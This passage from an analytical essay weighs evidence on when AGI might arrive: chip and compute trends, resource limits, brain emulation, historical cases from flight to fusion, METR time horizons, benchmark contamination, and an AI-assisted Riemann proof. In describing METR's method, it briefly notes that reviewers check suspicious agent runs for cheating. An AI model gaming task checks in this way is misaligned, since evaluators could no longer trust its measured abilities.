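By December 2026, the first of Dettmers's one or two years had passed, and chips had kept improving in the respect he considers most important. Epoch AI reported in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents, a measure that accounts for memory and communication between chips, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents per unit of arithmetic had therefore grown nearly 1.8-fold. Google's chips also improved. Between the second and third quarters, the number that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled.

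Dettmers's claim about performance per dollar holds up better. In 2020, Carlsmith priced a GPU that performed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at about $10,000, or 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar. The New Carlisle data center cost about $35 billion, including buildings and cooling, and delivers 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar. Much of that fourfold gain comes from counting 8-bit operations, one of the features Dettmers says can be added only once. Progress over those years looks slow, though the cost of the buildings hides some of it. GPUs are also not the only option, and Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* predicts that AI hardware will become more varied as companies such as Cerebras sell different kinds of chips.

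Whether scaling itself is ending is harder to judge. Grok 4, still the largest training run with a published compute estimate, dates from July 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons why giant runs are scarce. Most companies would have had to commit their chips for months and spread the run across several data centers, which is less efficient. Meanwhile, training existing models to reason gave similar gains for a tiny fraction of the compute. The second reason counts against Dettmers's conclusion even if he is right about chips, because models improved without giant runs. His deadline for scaling does not pass until the end of 2027.

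### Power, chips, data and money

No one disputes that growth on the recent scale must eventually slow, but people disagree about which shortage will come first.

**Electricity.** *Largest AI Data Center* puts the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s. If all of them used as much power as New Carlisle's do, they would draw about 32 gigawatts, or roughly 1% of the world's electricity generation, which is a manageable share. But if computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year and chips became no more efficient, the share would reach about 40% after four more years, so sustaining that growth would require more efficient chips.

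The computing power of the largest AI data center had been doubling about every seven months, but that growth has paused. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, until the second half of 2027. It then expects growth to return to the earlier trend as new sites open.

Developers have also increased compute by training models for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms can finish with a better model. If the trend holds, training runs will reach nine months around 2027. After that, developers will need more chips to maintain the same growth.

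Larger models need more training text, but the supply of good text is growing much more slowly than the models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that the largest training run of 2028 will use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP but have less than a quarter of the data that would suit a model of that size. It is unclear how much of the extra compute would be wasted. This run would also exceed Cotra's lifetime anchor.

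**Money.** Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Another two years of tripling would raise OpenAI's annual compute budget to $450 billion, more than 1% of US output. Cotra assumed that developers would never spend more than 1% of the largest economy's output on a single training run. A company could spend more than that only if AI was already earning enormous sums, or if investors were sure that it would.

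These limits make it unlikely that compute will grow as quickly in the 2030s as it did in the early 2020s. They matter little to a forecaster who expects AGI to need only 100 times more compute than today's largest training runs. One who expects it to need a billion times more should predict that AGI will arrive much later than the recent trend suggests, or expect better algorithms to make up the difference.

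### The state of brain emulation

Emulating a brain would avoid the need to discover a learning algorithm, because the copy would already have the brain's abilities. It requires recording the activity of a brain, mapping its wiring, and building a digital model that reproduces both.

The most thorough survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), found that the main obstacle to emulating a brain is a lack of data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Scientists have mapped every connection between neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*, but nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think a faithful emulation is increasingly plausible for animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, bees and small fish, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most.

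A complete map of the human brain is much further away. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a person close to a million times as many. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain?* says that mapping all the connections among 86 billion neurons is far beyond current technology and budgets. The researchers it describes propose combining detailed maps of small regions with statistics about cell types and scans of the whole brain. This would only approximate the brain, but an AGI doesn't need an exact copy.

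The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now regard human emulation as "a matter of when, not if", and probably a few decades off. "When, not if" is a judgment about what is possible in principle, but the timeline is a guess about engineering in a field where fewer than 500 people work directly on the goal. Landgrebe and Smith were right that the data for simulating a human brain do not exist. However, work on flies and fish suggests that scientists can collect such data for small brains, and that doing so for larger brains is harder and more expensive but not physically impossible.

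### Laws of nature and prices

Only a few of these limits come from physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and no signal can travel faster than light, so moving data will always take time. Neither limit is close to being a practical barrier. New Carlisle uses about 8 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is nearly 300 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, it is also about 40 times what a brain uses for equivalent work.

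Even the evolution anchor's search is possible in principle under the laws of physics, but it is hopeless in practice with existing technology. With today's chips, its 10⁴¹ operations would take as much energy as the world uses in 130 million years. If each operation erased a single bit at Landauer's minimum, the search would take as much as the world uses in six months. Practical operations erase many bits, so the true minimum for ordinary computers is higher, perhaps decades of the world's energy use.

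More money buys more electricity, chips, buildings and training time, usually after a delay, and better engineering makes them cheaper. Dettmers's rule, a pattern observed in many fields, is that steady gains take exponential resources. This makes each further gain more expensive but does not make any particular gain impossible. Still, if AGI cost more than the world produces in a decade, no government or company would build it, even if physics allowed it.

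Missing knowledge is harder to put in either group. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* considers the possibility that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that researchers have yet to find. In that case the compute for AGI might already be available, and the remaining cost would be research. A company can get a price for another million chips, but nobody can tell it how much money or time finding the algorithm would take.

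## Historical cases of technologies that were possible long before they were built, or were wrongly called impossible

Nobody can estimate how much work it will take to find an undiscovered algorithm, so people who forecast AGI often look at how long other technologies took to build once someone knew they were physically possible. That time depends on the starting date chosen, and most of the usual examples have two reasonable ones.

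| Technology | Evidence that it was possible | First working machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight with a pilot | Birds; George Cayley's principles for a fixed-wing aircraft, 1809 | 17 December 1903 | All of human history, or 94 years |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Leo Szilard's idea, 1933; the discovery of fission, December 1938 | 2 December 1942 | 9 years, or 4 years |
| Fusion power plant | The Sun, which Arthur Eddington attributed to fusion in 1920; the hydrogen bomb, 1952 | None by December 2026 | 106 years so far, or 74 |
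| Large quantum computer | The threshold theorem, 1996 | None by December 2026 | 30 years so far |

### Powered flight

Although birds prove that something heavier than air can fly, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb pointed out that they do not prove people can build a flying machine. He made his case in a magazine article, *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), and in an October 1903 essay reprinted in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He wrote that a pilot weighs more than any flying bird and that no engine responds the way muscle responds to nerves. His objection has the same form as the argument that a brain might work in a way no machine could copy.

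Newcomb's main argument was that a flying machine becomes harder to lift as it gets bigger. Doubling every dimension of a machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. If a model with a one-foot wingspan were enlarged to forty feet, each square foot would have to carry forty times as much. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

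The law is correct, but it applies only to machines of the same design. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could change the design, and Newcomb accepted this without changing his conclusion. Newcomb also imagined a wing ten feet square that would need a speed of up to a few hundred feet a second, and asked how the pilot would land. The Wright brothers' machine had about five times that wing area, so it could fly much more slowly. Orville Wright's telegram of 17 December 1903, which opens the NASA history *The Achievement of Flight*, reported four flights, the longest lasting 57 seconds, at an average of 31 miles an hour through the air, or about 45 feet a second.

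Newcomb's claim was about practice. He thought that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air, but that the twentieth century might discover new ones. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* reports finding no source for the popular line in which he calls flight "utterly impossible". The Wrights flew eight weeks after his 1903 essay, using wood, cloth, wire and a small gasoline engine. He still included the argument in his 1906 book, calling it about as complete as a demonstration of any physical fact could be.

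### Nuclear chain reactions

On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". A cable in the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933) reported this as a verdict on splitting the atom in general, but Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) explains that Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at nuclei. Both carry a positive charge and repel each other, so few protons cause a reaction, and accelerating them all takes more energy than the reactions release. Rutherford was right about that method, but his remark went further than his evidence. The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford knew neutrons might work better and played down the prospect because he feared a weapon, in which case the remark was not a sincere forecast.

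The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*. He thought of a better route the same day, according to Adams (2013) in *Anniversary*, although Atomic Archive quotes Szilard recalling that it was in October. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could cause two more. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ reactions.

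Szilard did not know of any such element. The history blog Nuclear Secrecy describes the patent he applied for in 1934 as a mixture of good ideas and mistakes. One of his proposed reactions relied on pairs of neutrons bound together, which nobody had observed. Another would have absorbed energy instead of releasing it. The blog concludes that a physicist could reasonably have dismissed the patent at the time.

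In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered the missing fact, that neutrons can split uranium. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that even then Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10%. Four years after the discovery, Fermi led the 49 scientists who started the first reactor, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*.

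Wattenberg (1993), in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, counts nine years from Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power to Fermi's reactor. For most of that time, nobody knew that a chain reaction was possible. Szilard knew only that it would be possible if the right element existed. Uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained chain reactions about two billion years earlier, which proved that they were possible, but scientists did not discover this until 1972. Once physicists knew about fission, they built a reactor in only four years, with a wartime budget and uranium, which chemists had known since 1789.

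### Fusion power

The Sun is proof that fusion is possible, but it is a poor model for a power plant. Its gravity holds the hot gas together, which no machine can copy. Its core also produces only about 280 watts per cubic meter, as much as a few old-fashioned light bulbs. A reactor has to run several times hotter than the Sun's core, at more than 100 million degrees Celsius, and confine the gas with magnets or compress the fuel with lasers.

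The hydrogen bomb showed in 1952 that people can release energy by fusion, but forecasts of controlled fusion have been poor. The physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a 1955 United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In 1980 the US Congress set a goal of operating a demonstration plant by about 2000. *Less Than 10 Years?* (Tyler August, 2026) describes the standing joke that commercial fusion is always ten years away. Some of the early dates depended on funding, however. A 1976 US government plan gave a different date for each level of spending. It projected that the lowest level would never produce fusion power, and Congress later spent less than that.

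In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel target, more than its lasers delivered to it. But TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) reports that the lasers used about 422 megajoules of electricity, 134 times the fusion energy released. nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026) notes that no fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumes.

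Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company, expects its SPARC machine to be the second to release more fusion energy than it takes to sustain the reaction. In August, Shankland (2026) wrote in the company's *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would start operating in the coming months. ITER, a much larger international reactor in France, had seven of the nine modules of its reaction chamber in place by the end of November, according to *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (Voltgrid News, 2026). Assembly has recently been ahead of schedule, but *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that the estimated cost of Europe's share alone has risen to €25.8 billion.

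Private companies still announce early dates. Helion planned to supply Microsoft with electricity in 2028, but by October 2026 technical problems were delaying the plan (Worrall, 2026, *Helion Admits Technical Problems are Delaying their Nuclear Fusion Timetable*). Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told journalists he was confident that by the late 2030s a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it uses. He expects a commercial reactor around the middle of the century, about a hundred years after the hydrogen bomb.

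### Large quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor big numbers fast enough to break much everyday encryption. But qubits are easily disturbed, and many physicists expected errors to ruin any long calculation.

The threshold theorem, which several groups proved in 1996, answers that worry in principle. Engineers can spread the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and keep correcting errors. If physical errors are rarer than a fixed threshold, and errors in different places are mostly independent, the logical error rate can be made as low as anyone likes. For the most widely used method, the rate is roughly:

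logical error rate ∝ (p / pₜₕ)^((d+1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate, pₜₕ is the threshold, and d measures the size of the code, which needs about 2d² physical qubits. Each time d increases by 2, the logical error rate falls by a factor of pₜₕ/p.

In 2024 Google's Willow chip cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14 each time the code distance, d, increased by 2, reaching 0.143% per round of correction at d = 7. Long calculations need a rate closer to one error in a trillion rounds. If the factor stayed the same, that would require d = 63 and about 8,000 physical qubits for each logical qubit. If better hardware raised the factor to 10, about 1,500 would be enough. The theorem guarantees that error correction can work at any physical error rate below the threshold, but the number of physical qubits needed depends on how far below it engineers can get.

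Skeptics have challenged quantum computing both in principle and in practice. The mathematician Gil Kalai objects in principle, arguing that noise in real devices is correlated in ways that will stop error correction from working. Google's result is evidence against this, though only on a small scale. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov raised a practical objection in 2018, arguing that engineers will never control the more than 10³⁰⁰ continuous quantities that describe the state of a thousand qubits. Defenders reply that error correction does not require controlling those quantities individually, but only a large working machine would settle the dispute.

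By December 2026, nobody had built a quantum computer able to break standard encryption. The Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated in 2025 that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take less than a week and fewer than a million noisy qubits, down from the 20 million qubits he and a colleague had estimated in 2019. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits. As with Cotra's forecast for AI, better algorithms greatly reduced the requirement before anyone improved the hardware. Scott Aaronson wrote in November 2025 that an error-corrected machine might run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election, though breaking real encryption would take a far larger machine.

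### Simon, Dreyfus and Lighthill

AI has its own history of failed forecasts. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. This includes physical work, so it is a stronger claim than AGI by 1985, and the date was wrong. In 1957, after success with a problem-solving program, he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Simon was right that a computer could beat the champion, but it took until 1997, four times as long as he predicted.

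The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such forecasts in *Alchemy and AI* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation. Researchers were trying to write the rules of intelligent thought as operations on symbols. Dreyfus argued that when people recognize a face or find the right thing to say, they mostly respond to the whole situation, drawing on bodily skills and shared culture that nobody could list as facts and rules. He thought that early successes with puzzles and games were little evidence that machines could acquire this kind of skill, and compared researchers to someone who climbs a tree and reports progress toward the moon.

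In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus accepted that some physical device could in principle reproduce the behavior of the nervous system. He doubted whether any digital computer could carry out the enormous calculations required to simulate the brain's physics. He also denied that such a simulation would vindicate researchers who wanted to capture thought in rules.

Dreyfus's critique was therefore mainly about one method, writing the rules by hand, and it has held up well. Researchers largely gave up on that method, and the programs that now recognize faces and hold conversations learned to do so from examples. Yet these programs run on digital computers, so anyone who took him to have ruled out conversation by computer was mistaken. Readers had misunderstood him this way from the start. In 1965 he reported that no program could yet play decent chess, and when one beat him two years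 later, his opponents celebrated as if he had said that none ever would.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed artificial intelligence research for the British government's science funding council. He found that its discoveries had fallen far short of what researchers had promised. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program has to consider multiplies with every step, so programs that solved toy problems failed on realistic ones.

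Chess shows what he meant. With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking ahead ten turns means examining 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, positions. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine 200 million positions a second, so this would take it about 34 days. But a program can skip any line of play that cannot affect its choice. At best, this reduces the number to about 2 × 30⁵, or 49 million, which would take Deep Blue a quarter of a second. The number still grows exponentially with the number of turns, but the exponent is half as large.

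Lighthill argued that shortcuts worked only when programmers supplied human knowledge of the particular problem, so success at one task would not carry over to others. British funding for AI fell sharply after his report. His argument described the programs of 1973 accurately, but it was wrong as a general claim about what was achievable in practice, because later programs could acquire such knowledge for themselves. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

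### Armstrong and Sotala's study of AI forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) assesses AI forecasters as a group, using a systematic collection of predictions rather than a few quotations. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some date for a machine with roughly human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, such as the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance or the midpoint of a range.

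The predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years, and seven were later than 2100. But about a third of the forecasters, whenever they were writing, expected human-level AI in 16 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Their best-known finding was that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts. It was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not classify anyone as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority, and several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Both accepted the correction. AI Impacts' *Can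 AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* includes Armstrong's new breakdown by group:

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but the people who had chosen to work on AGI were the most optimistic, as one would expect if optimism leads people to choose that work. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published. When Donald Michie polled computer scientists in the early 1970s, most expected human-level AI to take more than forty years, but the database seems to count his whole survey as one prediction. A collection of published forecasts therefore makes past researchers look more overconfident than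 they were.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that the 15 forecasts which had already failed showed the same pattern as the rest. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only forecasts whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed, and that excludes nearly all the long-range ones. People's habit of predicting AI in twenty years also doesn't make the latest such forecast false, because if they keep repeating it until AGI arrives, those who say it twenty years beforehand will be right.

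Armstrong and Sotala's more general reason for distrusting AGI forecasts is that experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who forecasts AGI may wait decades. This reason does not depend on the misread column. They also distinguished "grind", meaning progress through steady work and money, from "insight". Managers can estimate grind fairly well, but nobody knows when an insight will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis. In 2012, no one could have given good grounds for expecting a proof in 2026.

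### What a handful of cases can show

In these cases, the gap between a technology being possible and being built was sometimes long and sometimes short. So the fact that brains show AGI is possible does not mean it must be near, and seventy years of failure to build it do not mean it must be distant. The cases provide almost no evidence about whether AGI is possible in principle, since the Wrights' success with flight doesn't show what computers can do.

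These cases are also a biased sample. People retell the story of Rutherford and Szilard because Szilard's answer came within a day or so of Rutherford's dismissal, and If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of AI, uses it for that reason. People rarely tell stories about the many experts who called something impossible and were right. Newcomb complained in 1901 about the argument that "we have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". He mentioned an attempt, paid for by Congress, to make rain over Texas by exploding dynamite in the sky, which his scientific colleagues had correctly called absurd.

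Even a complete list of cases would not settle which ones resemble AGI. If AGI requires only a single discovery, as fission did, it could follow within a few years of that discovery, and nobody would foresee it long beforehand. If it requires solving a long series of engineering problems, fusion is a better comparison. Alchemy, to which Dreyfus compared AI research, fits neither pattern. Physicists turned bismuth into gold with a particle accelerator in 1980, so the alchemists' goal was possible all along, but the process cost vastly more than the gold was worth.

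Even after someone has chosen the cases, leaving out the unfinished ones can make the average gap too short. The two finished gaps in the first table, counted from Cayley and from the discovery of fission, average 49 years. That average excludes fusion and quantum computing, and fusion has already taken longer than 49 years. Anyone who wants a base rate from history has to include technologies that people sought and never got, and should choose the list before looking at how each one turned out.

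## What current AI systems show

Current AI systems provide more direct evidence about AGI than aircraft or reactors do, because researchers can give them the same tasks as people and compare the results. A program that completes a task shows that a machine can do it, in principle and in practice, but a failure shows only that this system failed with the tools and instructions it had at the time. For example, no program played decent chess in 1965, but one beat Dreyfus in 1967.

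AGI requires success at most or all cognitive tasks, and success at one reveals little about the rest. A failure that persists through several generations of systems while everything else improves may reflect a limit of the approach used to build them. So it matters how broad the successes are and which failures disappear as systems improve.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the best-known measure of progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its staff had noticed that AI agents, models that take many steps without supervision, often had the skills for each step of a job but could not complete enough steps in a row. METR therefore ranked tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

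METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience do each task as quickly as they can. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

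The curve has this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and β is 1:

| Success rate required | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | about 50 minutes |
| 99% | about 10 minutes |

The same agent could have a horizon of two working days or ten minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be. Both figures refer to how long the tasks take a person, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster.

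METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score the results. METR likens the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who often need longer than someone who already knows the project. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

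By May 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the best models properly, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

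The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

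An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At the current rate, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task. That could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether it did.

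A steady doubling time also does not mean that models are improving by equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. If that is right, task length is growing exponentially, but there is no clear answer to whether ability is too.

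### Work that needs judgment

Developers have made models better at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This works best when a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply to a choice such as which research question to pursue, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

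METR's update included two tasks of this harder kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, says that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal, however, reports that no model cleared the bar. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless a test could be borderline acceptable but still not useful to METR.

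If the ratings did rise that much in a year, language models' poor judgment looks more like a lag than a fixed limit. But two data points are not enough to show a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

A model can also lead on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, and still fall short at ordinary office work. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

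Progress has been uneven in the same way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. AGI would have to do both kinds of task, so a trend measured on one kind is good evidence that machines will soon do more of that kind, but much weaker evidence that they will soon do everything people do.

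### Naam's comparison with company data

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, at 80% success, with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own employees' use of AI. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

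OpenAI agrees about the direction of the gap. It acknowledged in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some of the report's figures. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

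The size of the gap is less certain, because Naam's two measures differ. His benchmark figure is an estimate converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a horizon that METR measured. METR's times also come from people new to the work. If an employee who knows the system needs 12 minutes for a job that would take a freelancer an hour, the company's figure will be a fifth of METR's.

Requiring 80% success widens the gap further. If agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon at OpenAI is probably two or three hours. That is more than ten times their 80% horizon of 12 minutes, while the ratio in the earlier example was only four. Success at OpenAI therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer, and the kind of work seems to matter more than its length.

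Impossible requests would have a similar effect. Suppose 15% of the jobs employees assign are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. To succeed at 80% of all jobs, an agent would then have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. For the agent with a 16-hour horizon, this would cut the 80% horizon from four hours to one. If 20% of jobs were impossible, even a perfect worker would succeed at only 80%.

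Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. A constant share of impossible jobs would not explain this, because it would lower the horizon without slowing its growth. Another possible explanation is that employees give agents harder jobs as the agents improve. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report, OpenAI wrote that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. But four months of data from one company cannot show whether harder jobs explain the slower growth.

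Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an employer can hand over to an AI agent. It has no bearing on whether AGI is possible in principle, since even an agent that is reliable for only 12 minutes proves that a machine can do those 12 minutes of work.

### Contaminated and gamed benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith go further than Naam and doubt that benchmark scores are evidence of general ability at all. Their first complaint is contamination: if a model's training data include the test questions or their answers, the model can score well from memory.

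Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on it, after finding that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private code, leading models scored only about 23% when it came out. They acknowledge that the newer problems are also longer and harder, so contamination accounts for only part of the drop.

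OpenAI's audit also found flaws that lower scores, whereas contamination raises them. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws, including tests that rejected working solutions. An unreliable benchmark can therefore understate what models can do as well as overstate it.

The other complaint is that companies game the measures. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people start aiming at it. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Landgrebe and Smith cite research showing that some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company enters ten equally good versions and chance moves each score by about 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

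Landgrebe and Smith conclude that contamination can rarely be ruled out, which weakens any inference from a test score to an ability. Their objection is fair for tests with published answers, but it applies less to METR's tasks, some of which are private, and hardly at all to the work that OpenAI employees assign to AI systems. The most reliable way to rule out contamination is to test a system on a problem whose answer nobody knows.

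### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was such a problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). No training data could have contained the proof, because mathematicians had sought one for more than 160 years without success.

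Gaming cannot explain the result either. A persuasive style can win votes on Chatbot Arena, but it does not affect whether a proof passes a computer check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, reports that computer checks also confirmed the proof, along with a later version of 76,000 lines.

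Landgrebe and Smith predicted that AI systems would fail if evaluators kept testing them on new material. A famous open problem has no known solution to memorize, so the proof is strong evidence against memorization as a general explanation of what these systems can do. Claude had learned from a large literature on prime numbers, but so has any mathematician who works on them.

Landgrebe and Smith can still reply that mathematics has fixed rules and definite answers, while their theory is about open environments that have neither. A proof does not show that a machine can handle a difficult conversation or manage a company. Mathematics is also where METR and Epoch AI would expect the best results, because a program can check the answer.

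Claude also did not work alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows what a mathematician and a machine can do together, but not how far Claude would have got without him. Even so, it is evidence against the claim that machines can only recombine known answers, because Claude helped find one that nobody knew.

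### Reliability on easy questions

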